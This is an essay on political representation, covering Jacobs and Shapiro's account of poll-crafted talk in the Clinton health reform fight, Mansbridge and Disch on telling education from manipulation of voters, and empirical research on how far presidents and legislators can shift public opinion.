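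Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, credits Young with challenging the assumption that only individuals, not groups, have a claim to representation. But he also puts her among theorists who still think mainly about legislatures and their constituencies, which is only partly fair. Young considers many other settings at least as important as parliaments, including commissions, party bodies and civic associations, and says she concentrates on parliaments because people argue about them most. Saward is more convincing when he says that such theories propose new forms of representation without examining how anyone comes to count as a representative.

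A constructivist could also question how independent social positions are. Young accepts that a person's position depends partly on how other people see them. If so, politicians who publicly describe a group as, say, hard-working or dangerous help create the position from which its members will later judge those politicians. But members would not have to accept the description. People whom politicians call dangerous know how police officers and employers treat them, and they can compare that treatment with what their representative tells them.

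## Jacobs and Shapiro on polling and crafted talk, 1993–2000

Young expected representatives to persuade constituents that they had decided rightly. American politicians of the 1990s used opinion polls to prepare for that task. In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argue that politicians usually choose a policy for reasons other than public opinion, such as their own convictions or the wishes of party activists, and then use polls and focus groups to find the words that will sell it. Jacobs and Shapiro call this crafted talk. It lets politicians look responsive while pursuing policies that most voters may not want. Many commentators believed that politicians also used polls to choose their policies, which Jacobs and Shapiro argue is mostly wrong.

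Votes and poll results alone do not show why a politician took a position, so Jacobs and Shapiro also used White House records and interviews. They spoke to more than 100 people who had advised or worked in the executive and legislative branches, according to Knapp's *Study shows Clinton ignored public will*, a news report on an early version of the research. They also analysed nearly two decades of news coverage of health care and tracked public opinion through polls. Their main case is President Bill Clinton's attempt in 1993 and 1994 to secure health insurance for every American.

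### How Clinton chose the plan

Theda Skocpol (1995), in *The Time is Never Ripe*, describes Clinton's options for health reform as a candidate in 1992. Under a "single-payer" system, tax-funded coverage would replace private insurance. Under "play or pay", employers would either insure their workers or pay a tax towards public coverage. Republicans preferred market reforms that did not aim to cover everyone. Clinton leaned towards play or pay in January 1992, but backed away when President George Bush attacked its payroll taxes. Advisers then convinced him to back a fourth approach, "competition within a budget". Private health plans would compete for customers through regional purchasing bodies, later named health alliances, and the government would limit the growth of spending.

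This approach promised universal coverage without large new taxes, and Clinton hoped that big employers and insurers would accept it. A task force under Hillary Rodham Clinton and the business consultant Ira Magaziner worked out the details, mostly between January and May 1993. Clinton's pollster, Stanley Greenberg, recalls in The New Republic's *Repeat the Question* that Magaziner needed three days to explain the result to the president's political advisers. Those advisers included the people who ran the polls, which suggests that the plan's design did not come from polling.

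Public opinion still influenced the plan more than one would expect from the book's thesis. Jacobs and Shapiro cite universal insurance and a requirement that employers help pay for it as examples of what the public wanted, and Clinton's plan included both. He also rejected single-payer partly because he expected voters to punish anyone who proposed new taxes. The thesis fits the alliances and spending limits much better. According to Greenberg, few people understood the alliances, and those who did mostly disliked them.

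### Selling it and attacking it

Greenberg's polls showed that voters worried most about cost, but the White House could say little about it because it had no convincing account of how the plan would save families money. The polls also showed that "knowing I will be covered" aroused strong feelings and held up best against attacks. Clinton therefore presented the plan as "health security", and showed a health security card when he addressed Congress on 22 September 1993. The White House had used the polls to change its message but not its policy, which is what Jacobs and Shapiro mean by crafted talk. They describe the usual technique as priming, in which politicians draw attention to the considerations that favour their policy instead of arguing for it on its merits.

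The health alliances would have been new public bodies with legal powers over employers and insurers, but the administration was evasive about them. Skocpol quotes a government pamphlet that described them as groups of individuals, families and local businesses who pooled their purchasing power, which made them sound voluntary. By February 1994 only one American in four claimed to know what a health alliance was. Skocpol thinks the administration's vagueness left people open to whatever the plan's opponents told them.

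The plan's opponents also read the polls. On 2 December 1993 the Republican strategist William Kristol sent a memo urging the party to defeat the plan completely. He noted that most Americans were satisfied with their own care, and advised Republicans to keep repeating that mandatory alliances and price controls would ruin its quality. Many people both feared losing their insurance and liked the care they had, so each side appealed to the attitude that helped its case. Interest groups spent more than $100 million in 1993 and 1994 trying to influence the outcome.

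Newspapers and television covered the political conflict over the health care plan more fully than the plan's contents. Jacobs and Shapiro found that coverage of health care had followed the growing polarization among politicians since the 1970s but also exaggerated it. In *Responsive Partisanship*, Kriner and Reeves (2014) counted every statement on reform by a member of Congress in front-page *New York Times* articles from September 1993 to September 1994. They found 160 in favour, 163 against and 114 that took no clear position. Whatever message the White House had prepared, people who relied on that front page would have seen about as much opposition as support from members of Congress.

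### Why support fell

Skocpol reports that polls showed strong support for the health plan in the weeks after Clinton's speech. Greenberg had expected the speech to raise support further, but the number of enthusiastic supporters fell. *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Health Reform that Puts the Consumer in Charge* (Franc 1994), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, which opposed the plan, cites a Time/CNN poll from 2–3 March 1994 that found 45% against the plan and 41% for it. Jacobs and Shapiro estimate that support fell by roughly 20 percentage points in total between September 1993 and the following summer. *What Happened to Americans' Support for the Clinton Health Plan?* (Blendon, Brodie and Benson 1995) reports a steeper fall, from 71% to 43% within twelve months. Pollsters asked about the plan in different ways, so the two estimates need not conflict. Congress gave up on reform at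 the end of the summer.

Jacobs and Shapiro think the political conflict and news coverage of it made people stop thinking about the country's needs and start fearing for their own care. Greenberg also found that people judged the plan by what it would do to their families, but he thinks they reached their conclusions themselves, months before opponents could caricature it. Blendon and colleagues blame the administration's own choices in developing the plan. A hostile reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books complains that Jacobs and Shapiro pay little attention to the plan's defects, which are an obvious alternative explanation for its unpopularity.

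Kriner and Reeves tested some of these explanations on 76,675 survey responses about the Clinton plan. Party mattered far more than age, income or race. Other things being equal, a Democrat had a 66% chance of supporting reform and a Republican 26%. Republican support was near 30% in the autumn of 1993, when Republican politicians had said little. By the summer of 1994, after those politicians had turned against the plan, it had fallen by almost half. Kriner and Reeves conclude that voters were following their own party's politicians.

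The Republican figures fit that conclusion well, but Democratic politicians also spoke more strongly for reform in 1994, and support among Democratic voters still slipped slightly. As in the invented districts, the correlation alone also cannot show whether politicians led public opinion or followed it. Kristol's memo cited falling support since September as a reason to attack, so opponents were responding to public opinion as well as trying to change it.

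Kriner and Reeves also found little sign that older people turned against the plan over time, whereas Blendon and colleagues say it lost substantial support among them. Both can be right, because Kriner and Reeves measured the gap between older and younger people of the same party, which can stay the same while support falls in every age group.

Because the plan failed, the case is much better evidence that politicians try to shape opinion than that they succeed. The White House had a professional polling operation and 48 million viewers for the September speech, and it still lost ground. Opponents may have had more success, but their task was easier. Jacobs and Shapiro point out that people who feel uncertain about a big change tend to avoid the risk, so an opponent only has to raise doubts. Broader research on how far presidents can move opinion has found similar limits.

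Pew Research Center's *Gloomy Doctors and “Scared Public” Spurn Clinton Plan But Favor Reform Principles* reports a 1994 poll in which Americans had turned against the "Clinton plan" but still strongly supported universal coverage. Jacobs and Shapiro would expect this, because they distinguish people's judgments of a particular proposal, which politicians can sometimes change, from their values and long-term preferences, which rarely change quickly. The health care fight therefore gives constructivists only limited support, since it changed opinions of one plan for universal coverage but there is little sign that it changed whether people wanted universal coverage.

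### The Republican Congress after 1994

In November 1994 Republicans won the House of Representatives for the first time in four decades. Under their new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, they tried to enact their campaign programme, the "Contract with America". They also sought large cuts to planned spending on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to help pay for a tax cut. Jacobs and Shapiro find the same pattern as before. Republican leaders chose policies they and their activists wanted, trusted well-tested phrases about "big government" to win people over, and met resistance from Democrats and the press. This second case makes it less likely that the first merely reflected Clinton's habits or the particular difficulty of health insurance.

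The book found that after the defeat of 1994 Clinton "in effect pursued a median voter strategy", moving towards the middle of public opinion on welfare and the budget. The Claremont reviewer quotes this finding and calls it a major qualification of the thesis. Jacobs and Shapiro allow for this by saying that politicians become more responsive when a presidential election is near. But Clinton's change also suggests that losing an election can teach a politician to follow opinion, as the standard view predicts.

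### The evidence for a decline

Jacobs and Shapiro also claim that American politicians have become less responsive since the 1970s. For their 1997 report, they examined whether the government acted on welfare, crime, Social Security and health care after a majority had come to want a change. It did so in 14 of 38 cases (37%) in the first two years of Clinton's presidency, compared with 67% of cases in Ronald Reagan's second term.

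If the 38 cases were a random sample, the true rate for Clinton's first two years could plausibly lie anywhere between 23% and 53%, which is still well below Reagan's. But Jacobs and Shapiro chose the four issues, and a different four might have given another result. The method also counts only cases in which the public wanted change, which Congress can easily block. One objection is that Congress stopped Clinton from doing what the public wanted. According to Knapp, Jacobs and Shapiro replied that the evidence showed he generally developed policy from his own convictions. That is relevant to Clinton's motives, but the 37% measures what the whole government did.

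Jacobs and Shapiro explain the decline by politicians' incentives. Politicians want to win elections and to enact particular policies. Since the 1970s the two parties have moved apart, and members of Congress have become more independent of their leaders. Activists and donors have strong views and can support a challenger in the next primary, the election in which a party chooses its candidate. A member who moves towards the average voter can therefore lose money, volunteers and the nomination. Jacobs and Shapiro give the example of Clinton's impeachment in 1998. Nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed removing him, but moderate Republicans had reason to fear their own party more than the public.

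The American Prospect's *Guise and Pols*, a review by the pollster Daniel Yankelovich, lists two more causes from the book: the growth of interest groups, and divided government, in which one party holds the presidency and the other controls the legislature. Divided government fits the figures badly, because the rate was 37% during Clinton's first two years, when Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency. The rate was 67% during a Reagan term in which Democrats controlled the House throughout.

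Shapiro had helped produce some of the best evidence that policy follows opinion. Page and Shapiro (1983) compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. The two often moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent. They concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, although they warned against assuming that the government was responsive in general. This is consistent with the later book, in which Jacobs and Shapiro say that responsiveness fell after the period covered by the 1983 study. The earlier study leaves open how politicians' speeches, as distinct from policies, had influenced opinion beforehand.

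Later work is harder to reconcile with a general decline. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien compare Canada, Britain and the United States and find that policy responds to what the public wants, and that voters change their demands and rein in a government that has gone too far in one direction. A government could broadly follow the public in this way and still pass many laws that a majority opposes. *Responding to whom?* (2024) cites research by Lax and Phillips showing that policy in American states matches majority opinion only about half the time, and a similar European study that found a figure of 63%. These results support the claim that politicians often depart from majority opinion, but a single measurement cannot show whether they do so more than they used to.

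Jacobs and James Druckman later studied the private polls and confidential memos of Presidents Johnson, Nixon and Reagan for their book *Who Governs?*. According to MinnPost (2015), they argue that these presidents used polling to manipulate the public while governing largely for their most powerful supporters. If so, crafted talk was already well established in the 1960s, before the supposed decline. Jacobs and Shapiro based Reagan's 67% on majorities that existed before the government acted, but the White House may have helped to create some of those majorities.

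### When crafted talk is manipulation

Jacobs and Shapiro condemn crafted talk, which they call manipulation. They use the political scientist John Zaller's definition of manipulation, which is leading people to opinions they would not hold if they knew the best available information and analysis. They do not object to politicians who follow the polls. They think it odd that a democracy has an insulting word for doing so, and trace how politicians have used "pander" against rivals who sided with the public, as Senator Robert Dole did in 1971 against Democrats who opposed the Vietnam War.

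By that definition, using a poll to choose words does not by itself make a message manipulative. Clinton's plan was meant to guarantee coverage, so fully informed people could still have accepted the "security" theme, although it drew attention away from costs. The pamphlet's account of the alliances looks much more manipulative, because it hid what readers needed to know to judge them. Kristol's warning about the quality of care was a prediction that experts disputed, so applying Zaller's test to it requires someone to decide whose analysis was best. Jacobs and Shapiro are persuasive about the intention behind crafted talk, but their definition depends on what the talk leads people to believe, which has to be checked for each message.

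Jacobs and Shapiro allow leaders to defy the public at times. Franklin Roosevelt armed merchant ships before the United States entered the Second World War, and Nixon opened relations with China, and the public could judge both decisions and the reasons for them afterwards. Jacobs and Shapiro are most worried by politicians who ignore public opinion without giving the explanation that Pitkin required. But the Republicans who impeached Clinton openly justified themselves by appealing to principle and constitutional duty, and Jacobs and Shapiro still call their actions undemocratic. They evidently don't consider an explanation enough when a large and steady majority disagrees.

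As a remedy, Jacobs and Shapiro propose a right of citizens to debate and judge the government without facing "poll-honed campaigns to manipulate their evaluations". The Claremont reviewer replies that nobody could enforce such a right without severely limiting what elected officials may say. Jacobs and Shapiro also want better public deliberation and more journalism that confronts politicians when they depart from public opinion. Yankelovich doubts that these changes would overcome the incentives the book describes.

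Yankelovich's more serious objection is that Jacobs and Shapiro separate the public's choices from the politicians' choices too sharply. In his view, people know their own values but seldom know what these imply for a complicated policy until leaders have set out some options. One of Jacobs and Shapiro's own examples supports him. During the health care debate, pollsters kept asking people whether they favoured or opposed Clinton's plan, but rarely asked about single-payer insurance, because it had no chance of passing Congress. Politicians had already narrowed the options before the public gave its opinion.

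## Mansbridge on educating and manipulating voters, 2003

If Yankelovich is right that people often need leaders to show them what their values imply for policy, some influence on public opinion helps voters. A theory of representation has to distinguish this influence from the manipulation that Jacobs and Shapiro condemned, and Mansbridge (2003) tried to do so in *Rethinking Representation*. Political scientists had recently described several ways American legislators relate to their constituents, and Mansbridge asked what would count as good representation in each.

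### Representing the voters of the next election

In the traditional model, which Mansbridge calls "promissory" representation, candidates make promises during a campaign and voters later judge whether they kept them. But research on retrospective voting suggested that many voters judge how things turned out over the whole term. A representative who expects this will try to please voters as they will be at the next election. Mansbridge calls this anticipatory representation.

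In Mansbridge's model, voters elect a representative at time 1, the representative acts in office at time 2, and voters judge the representative at the next election, time 3. Under promissory representation, what voters wanted at time 1 controls what the representative does at time 2. Under anticipatory representation, the representative acts at time 2 with the voters of time 3 in mind. Their future judgment cannot cause anything at time 2, so the representative acts on a belief about what they will want. That belief may be wrong, but the representative can help make it true by using the time in office to change what voters will want at time 3.

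Suppose a candidate promises a bypass that will take lorries out of a market town, and 70% of voters want it. After the election, engineers discover that the road would expose 400 homes to flooding. The representative votes against the road and publishes the engineers' findings, and by the next election 65% of voters are glad it wasn't built. If representatives are judged by whether they keep their promises, this one has failed, even though voters who learned about the flooding wanted this vote. By the same standard, building the road would have been a success even if most of the town had come to regret it.

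Approval at time 3 is no better a test, because the representative could have won the same 65% by inventing the flood risk. Mansbridge therefore looks at what happens between the elections, above all how well representatives and constituents inform one another.

*Rethinking Representation* also describes "gyroscopic" representatives, who follow their own principles and common sense, and "surrogate" representatives, who speak for people outside their districts. Mansbridge considers all these forms legitimate, although only the promissory form meets the usual criteria for accountability. For the others, she proposes criteria that mostly concern the quality of deliberation across the whole political system.

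Klausen, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Why show up?*, studied anticipatory representation by interviewing elected representatives in three Norwegian municipalities about why they attend public meetings. The interviews covered meetings as places to listen, convince and deliberate. A politician can use the same meeting to find out what voters are likely to want and to try to change it, so an observer may struggle to tell which of these the politician came to do.

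### Three messages about a bypass

Mansbridge calls influence "education" when it works through arguments on the merits and serves the interests of the people it reaches. Manipulation is influence that fails this test, typically because it deceives people or leads them to act against their interests. The distinction therefore depends on what interests are. In *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, Mansbridge defines them as what people would want if they were fully informed about the issue and one another. Mansbridge also calls these "enlightened preferences" and expects good deliberation to bring people closer to them. They are hypothetical, so nobody can observe them directly, and Mansbridge admits that people will keep disputing what is in anyone's interest.

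The representative in the market town could send constituents any of three messages. A letter could accurately report the engineers' findings and the number of pedestrians lorries injure in the town centre each year. A leaflet could show a flooded kitchen and correctly state that the road would flood 400 homes, but leave out the injuries. Or the representative could say in a speech that the road would flood 4,000 homes, knowing that the figure is 400.

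The letter is education because constituents would need both facts to reach an informed view. The representative's hope of winning votes by sending it does not change that.

The leaflet is much harder to classify, because everything in it is true. Under Mansbridge's test, the answer depends on what its readers would prefer if they also knew about the injuries. A family living beside the river might oppose the road just as firmly, but parents whose children walk to school along the high street might change their minds. The leaflet could therefore educate some readers, by bringing them closer to their enlightened preferences, and manipulate others, by taking them further away.

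The speech looks like manipulation, but it may not harm voters' interests. Suppose most voters would still oppose the road if they knew that the real figure was 400. The lie has then led them to the opinion they would have held with full information. By the standard of enlightened preferences they have lost nothing, yet the representative has clearly wronged them.

### Disch's objections

Disch (2011) argues that if people dispute what their interests are, nobody can use those interests to distinguish education from manipulation. Supporters of the bypass will say the town's real interest is safe streets, and opponents will say it is dry homes, so each side will call its own leaflet education and the other side's manipulation.

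More information may not end it either. Disch starts from research which found that people's preferences depend on the context in which they form them. If someone would reach one conclusion after hearing about the flooding first and another after hearing about the injuries first, there may be no single answer to what that person would prefer with full information. This difficulty seems deeper to me because it would remain even if everyone in the town were honest and well informed.

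Other writers worry about who decides what people's interests are. McCoy points out that commentators who accuse people of voting against their interests assume a standard that outsiders can know. The Equality by Lot blog post *The ideology behind the notion of the deliberative transformation* (2026) goes further, arguing that treating the values people hold after deliberation as their true ones leads to rule by an enlightened elite. This criticism is unfair to Mansbridge, who defines interests by what people themselves would prefer and gives nobody the authority to overrule their votes. But a representative who ignores constituents and believes they will be grateful later can easily use this idea as an excuse.

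Research on the 2010 American health reform shows how hard it is to tell whether legislators who depart from constituents' stated preferences are serving those constituents' interests. Bradley and Chen, in *Participation without Representation?*, found that Democratic legislators' votes reflected the stated preferences of younger adults in their districts but not those of older constituents. They also found preliminary evidence, in the law's Medicare provisions and the legislators' floor speeches, that the legislators were serving older people's underlying interests.

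That reading requires the researchers to decide that the law was good for older people, which many older people denied. Party loyalty could also explain the votes. Mansbridge defines anticipatory representatives as those who aim at what voters will approve of at the next election. That election came about eight months after the law passed, before most of its main provisions took effect, and older voters favoured Republicans by a wide margin. If the legislators expected older voters to approve of the law by then, they were wrong.

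Disch's other objection concerns the motives of speakers. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished communicative action, which aims at understanding, from strategic action, which aims at winning. Theorists of deliberation often associate education with communicative action and manipulation with strategic action. Disch replies that politicians who face an election cannot stop trying to win, and that democracy would be worse if they did. If supporters of the bypass published the injury figures only to defeat the representative, the town would still learn something important. Competition also gives politicians a reason to look for new ways of describing a problem, which may show people that they have a stake in it. In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch, who was then also a member of the Ann Arbor City Council, says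 that people want both control over their representatives and "creativity from them".

In the title of a chapter on manipulation in *Making Constituencies* (2021), Disch asks how anyone would recognize it and whether it is worth worrying about. Rubinelli (2023), reviewing the book, explains that Disch is concerned with how institutions mobilize and polarize constituencies, and does not think the real problem is that voters misunderstand their interests or that leaders trick them into voting against those interests. Disch proposes to judge representation by its reflexivity, meaning how far a political system invites and takes up objections from the people it represents.

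### Replies on Mansbridge's side

Mansbridge allows speakers to argue from self-interest. *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* criticizes Hannah Arendt, Carl Schmitt and Habermas's early work for treating law as legitimate only when it comes from reasoning about the common good. Mansbridge thinks people will find it almost impossible to reach a fair settlement if they keep their self-interest out of the discussion. Homeowners by the river should be able to say the road would hurt them, and others should be able to question how badly. If the conflict remains, the town can bargain or vote, and the deliberation will still have succeeded by clarifying what the two sides disagree about.

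On this view, wanting to win does not turn education into manipulation, which answers much of Disch's objection about motives. The view helps less with the leaflet, because readers do not know that the author has left out the injuries. When homeowners announce that they are protecting their homes, by contrast, everyone can discount what they say. Crafted talk usually resembles the leaflet more than open bargaining.

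As for contested interests, a defender of Mansbridge can point out that people often apply standards whose meaning they dispute. Lawyers argue about what counts as "reasonable" care, but courts still find some drivers careless. Mansbridge also suggests that decisions last longer when they rest on interests people understand fairly well, because people can then continue to support them. As a rough test, if the townspeople later learn about both the flooding and the injuries and still support the decision, the representative probably educated them. The test fails when manipulation works best, because nobody ever finds out what the representative left out.

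In later articles, Mansbridge relies less on judging particular messages and more on the relationship between representatives and constituents. *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge 2008) recommends choosing representatives who already want what their constituents want, especially when they will face unpredictable decisions and be hard to monitor. Voters would then depend less on the threat of defeat and more on representatives explaining their decisions and discussing them with constituents. Such representatives would have less reason to change voters' minds before time 3. But candidates would have more reason to mislead voters about their beliefs at time 1, so selection partly moves the problem to an earlier election.

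Mansbridge later developed the idea of recursive representation, in which representatives and constituents respond to each other repeatedly and each may change position. The representative in the market town would explain the flood risk, hear from parents about the lorries, reconsider, and then answer them. Mansbridge (2020), in *Representation Failure*, argues that such contact brings a political system closer to the ideal of citizens as authors of their own laws, although not even a direct democracy could fully achieve that ideal. Gentile Fusillo (2023), in *Between the square and the circle*, builds on recursive representation to revise constructivist accounts from the point of view of the representative, who alternates between consulting constituents and deliberating with other legislators.

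Recursive contact gives constituents a chance to correct a misleading message, which they lack when they only receive leaflets. But according to LSE's *Recursive communication* (2017), a report on one of Mansbridge's talks, Mansbridge said that such communication does not exist in government today and is not even a goal. Mansbridge also accepted that critics such as the media and political parties probably do not fit neatly into the model, and described recursion as one part of a larger system. These critics matter because constituents seldom know enough to catch a false claim about an engineers' report, while a journalist or rival politician is much more likely to do so.

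James (2015), in *Constituency Deliberation*, accepts more of Disch's case than Mansbridge does. James thinks it is empirically impossible to tell legitimate education from illegitimate manipulation, and he drops the requirement that representatives respond to interests constituents already had. He also thinks that elite competition and opportunities for popular protest are not enough to make representation democratic. He retains deliberation between representatives and constituents, who influence each other, though unequally. Some of what they say will be strategic, so James judges the system as a whole and favours institutions that let constituents answer what representatives say about their interests.

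In another article from the same year, *Two Concepts of Constituency*, James proposes assigning voters at random to permanent constituencies. Each would elect five members by the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates. Any group with just over a sixth of the votes could elect one of the five, which would help ethnic minorities win seats. James hopes these constituencies would deliberate about the national interest, since each would be a cross-section of the country.

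The scheme would also help here because five members, probably from several parties, would answer to the same voters and could correct one another's claims in front of them. But neighbours would no longer share a constituency, so people worried about the bypass would find it harder to question anyone about it together.

### Condemning a lie without a theory of interests

James's claim of impossibility is too strong when applied to outright lies. To show that the speech about 4,000 homes was deceptive, an investigator needs the engineers' report and some evidence that the representative had read it. The investigator doesn't need to decide whether the town would be better off with a bypass.

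We also don't need such a view to explain why the lie was wrong. Whatever the townspeople care about, they need to know roughly how many homes would flood to act on it. The lie deprives them of that knowledge and of the chance to object, since people cannot object to a deception they do not know about. So it undermines Pitkin's no-objection condition and any other standard that depends on constituents answering back. This explains why the representative wronged even voters who would have opposed the road anyway.

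The argument still relies on a claim about interests, because it assumes that people have an interest in not being deceived. But people who disagree completely about the bypass can share that assumption. The argument also allows exceptions that citizens could agree to in advance, such as secrecy about troop movements in a war.

The leaflet is still hard to judge. No leaflet can include everything, so a rule against all omissions would ban most political speech, and deciding which omissions matter brings back the dispute over the town's interests. Judging the wider system, as both Mansbridge and James recommend, makes it easier to tell whether the leaflet misled the town, because one can check whether its readers also heard about the injuries from somebody else.

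## How far leaders can move opinion, 2003–2026

If the leaflet about the bypass changed nobody's mind, it matters much less whether it educated or misled the town. Constructivism is partly a claim about cause and effect, and political scientists have tested parts of it with polls, repeated interviews and experiments.

A representative who campaigns against the bypass could affect the town in four ways. Residents who wanted the road might come to oppose it. Others might keep their opinion of the road but start basing their vote on it rather than on taxes. Families in the low-lying streets might begin to see themselves as a group with a common cause. And residents might come to trust the representative more, whatever they think of the road. Each effect can occur without the others, so each needs separate evidence.

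### Presidents and the polls

American presidents can address the whole country, so they should be good at changing opinion. In *On Deaf Ears* (2003), the political scientist George Edwards analysed hundreds of polls to see whether opinion moved after presidents campaigned for their policies. He focused on Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton, whom most observers considered excellent communicators, because if they could not move the public, other presidents probably couldn't either.

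Reagan campaigned for military aid to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Allen (2013), reviewing Roger Peace's *A Call to Conscience*, counts three national television addresses and 22 radio addresses on the subject, more than Reagan gave on any other. In July 1987, after Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North pleaded for the aid at congressional hearings, the White House said that its pollster had found new supporters. But the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Urges Congress to Give Contras More Aid* cites a New York Times/CBS poll that found little change, with 35% in favour and 51% against. In January 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Polls Indicate Many Dispute Reagan View* reported a CBS poll with 30% in favour and 58% against. Reagan complained in his memoirs that many Americans did not know where Nicaragua was.

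Longer comparisons gave similar results. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Clinton and Health Care* (2012), a blog post about the book, reports that support for Reagan's positions on taxes, defence and welfare was, if anything, lower at the end of his eight years than at the beginning. Support rose after a president's speeches in only two cases, Reagan's bombing of Libya and the 1991 Gulf War. Edwards's *The Potential for Presidential Leadership* (2020) extends the argument to George W. Bush's plan for Social Security, Barack Obama's health law and most of Donald Trump's main policies. Edwards concludes that successful presidents find policies the public is already prepared to accept and make the most of them.

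There is strong evidence that presidents seldom shift national opinion by much, but before-and-after polls would miss smaller effects. If two polls each question 1,000 people, a change of less than about four points could easily be chance. Pew Research Center's *Can presidential speeches change minds?* also notes that pollsters seldom asked about an issue in the same words shortly before and after a speech. About a third of Americans backed a budget deal both before and after George H. W. Bush defended it on television in October 1990. But the share with no opinion rose from 3% in the earlier survey to 24% in the later one, so opposition must have fallen by about 20 points. The speech may have caused this, or the second pollster may have made it easier to answer "don't know".

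A national average can also hide movements in opposite directions. While Obama sought support for military action in Syria in 2013, Republican opposition rose from 40% to 70% in a week, according to Pew. A president who wins over some supporters while provoking the other party may leave the average unchanged.

Edwards also notes that opinion usually moves away from the president's position. This doesn't necessarily mean speeches backfire. Reagan asked for more defence spending and got it, and people who had wanted some increase may have felt that spending was now high enough. If so, they were responding to the policy, as Soroka and Wlezien would expect, rather than to Reagan's arguments for it.

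### Speaking up for popular policies

In *Who Leads Whom?* (2006), the political scientist Brandice Canes-Wrone offered an explanation of why presidents keep making speeches if they can't change opinion. She studied when presidents appeal to the public and what they gain in Congress. According to The Monkey Cage's *What Can Presidential Speeches Do?* (2011), she went through every prime-time presidential address from 1957 to 2000, except State of the Union addresses, and found polls on 99 of the domestic proposals in them. On average, 56% of the public supported the president's proposal, so presidents mostly promoted policies that were already popular.

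Canes-Wrone then compared 1,225 presidential budget proposals with what Congress enacted. Presidents had made public appeals about 79 of them. On domestic items, an appeal brought spending 11 to 16 percentage points closer to what the president had proposed. On foreign items the difference was only about 2 points.

Canes-Wrone (2001) describes how Reagan promoted his income tax cut on television in July 1981, less than two days before the House voted on it. The Democratic Speaker had thought his side had the votes to defeat it. The morning after the broadcast, callers flooded the office of Beverly Byron, a Democrat who then voted with Reagan, and the tax cut passed. In a 2006 interview in the Princeton Weekly Bulletin, *Public opinion plays shifting role in presidential policy decisions*, Canes-Wrone says that appeals work best when the public wants something that Congress is resisting. Reagan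 only needed to make people who already wanted lower taxes care enough to call.

This is influence over which issues matter. PolicyEd's *How Much Can Leaders Shape or Lead Mass Opinion?* (2023), which presents Canes-Wrone's work, argues that leaders can make everyday issues more prominent but cannot change people's views on them. The budget figures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because they record what Congress did, not what voters were thinking about. Canes-Wrone's statistical model accounts for presidents choosing topics on which Congress already agrees with them. But the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige, commenting on the Monkey Cage article, points out that a president who cares enough to give a speech will probably also bargain harder in private.

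Canes-Wrone makes an exception for foreign policy, where a president may be the public's main source of information. Few Americans had firm views on Bosnia when Clinton argued for sending troops there, and few interest groups opposed him. The same explanation would cover Libya and the Gulf War. It doesn't cover Reagan's policy on the Contras, but by 1987 his opponents in Congress had been arguing against that policy for years. Presidents seem to lead opinion most easily when few people are arguing against them.

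### Voters who follow their candidate

By election day, people who like a candidate usually like the candidate's policies too. A single poll can't show which came first, so the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used panel studies, which interview the same people several times. In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes, and Al Gore opposed the idea. A voter who liked both Gore and the idea could resolve the conflict by switching to Bush or by no longer supporting the idea. Repeated interviews can show which change voters make.

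Lenz published the results in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) and summarized them in YouGov's *Informed Voters Should See Psychiatrists* (2012). Voters' earlier views on policy rarely led them to change their vote, or even their approval of a candidate, during a campaign. They usually chose a candidate for some other reason, such as the state of the economy in the election year, and then adopted that candidate's policies.

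This and Edwards's claim can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Suppose 50 voters support each candidate, and 25 in each group like the investment plan. During the campaign, that number rises to 35 among voters whose candidate proposed the plan and falls to 15 among the rival's voters. Twenty people have changed their minds to match their candidate, but support for the plan in a national poll is still 50%.

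Lenz's work also casts doubt on priming, the technique that Jacobs and Shapiro thought politicians used to sell their policies. Researchers had noticed that when a campaign concentrates on an issue, people's views on it become more closely related to their votes, and inferred that the campaign had made the issue more important to voters. In a 2009 article, Lenz reanalysed four such cases and found little sign of this. People had learned where the candidates stood and then changed their own positions, which produces the same pattern.

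Panel studies still can't show whether voters defer to a politician they like or are persuaded by that politician's arguments. Later research has tried to separate these explanations. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, played people speeches for and against immigration by both Obama and Trump, and compared the effects with those of an actor reading the same words. In some cases, the leaders influenced beliefs more than the words alone could explain.

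That supports Lenz, and so does research on political parties. The Danish political scientists Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard interviewed the same voters before and after their parties reversed position on two major welfare issues. Many voters moved with their party, even when they had previously held the opposite view. The presidents Edwards studied had mostly tried to win over the whole country, which is much harder than persuading their own party's supporters.

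### Town halls and letters

Experiments give the clearest evidence of cause and effect, because researchers choose at random who hears from the politician. For *Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion* (2015), Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues arranged 19 online meetings in 2006 between 12 members of the House of Representatives and groups of about 20 constituents. Everyone in the study received background reading on immigration, and some, chosen at random, could also question their member for 35 minutes. A week later, the researchers asked everyone for their opinions.

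Attending a meeting moved people about 14 points on a 0–100 scale toward the member's position on whether undocumented immigrants should be able to become citizens. Trust in the member rose by 12 points, and the share who intended to vote for the member rose by 14 percentage points. Their actual votes also seemed to shift by about 10 points, but that result could easily be due to chance.

The researchers repeated the experiment in July 2008 with Senator Carl Levin, who met 175 constituents at once to discuss the treatment of terrorism suspects. Those who attended moved 9 points closer to Levin on waterboarding, although the evidence for this was weaker, and trust in him rose by 11 points. They moved no closer to him on closing the prison at Guantánamo Bay, which never came up. Similarly, people in the 2006 study had moved very little on legal immigration, which the meetings barely covered.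 These results make it less likely that people adopted all of the politician's positions simply because they liked the politician more. In both studies, constituents from other parties moved about as much as those from the member's own party.

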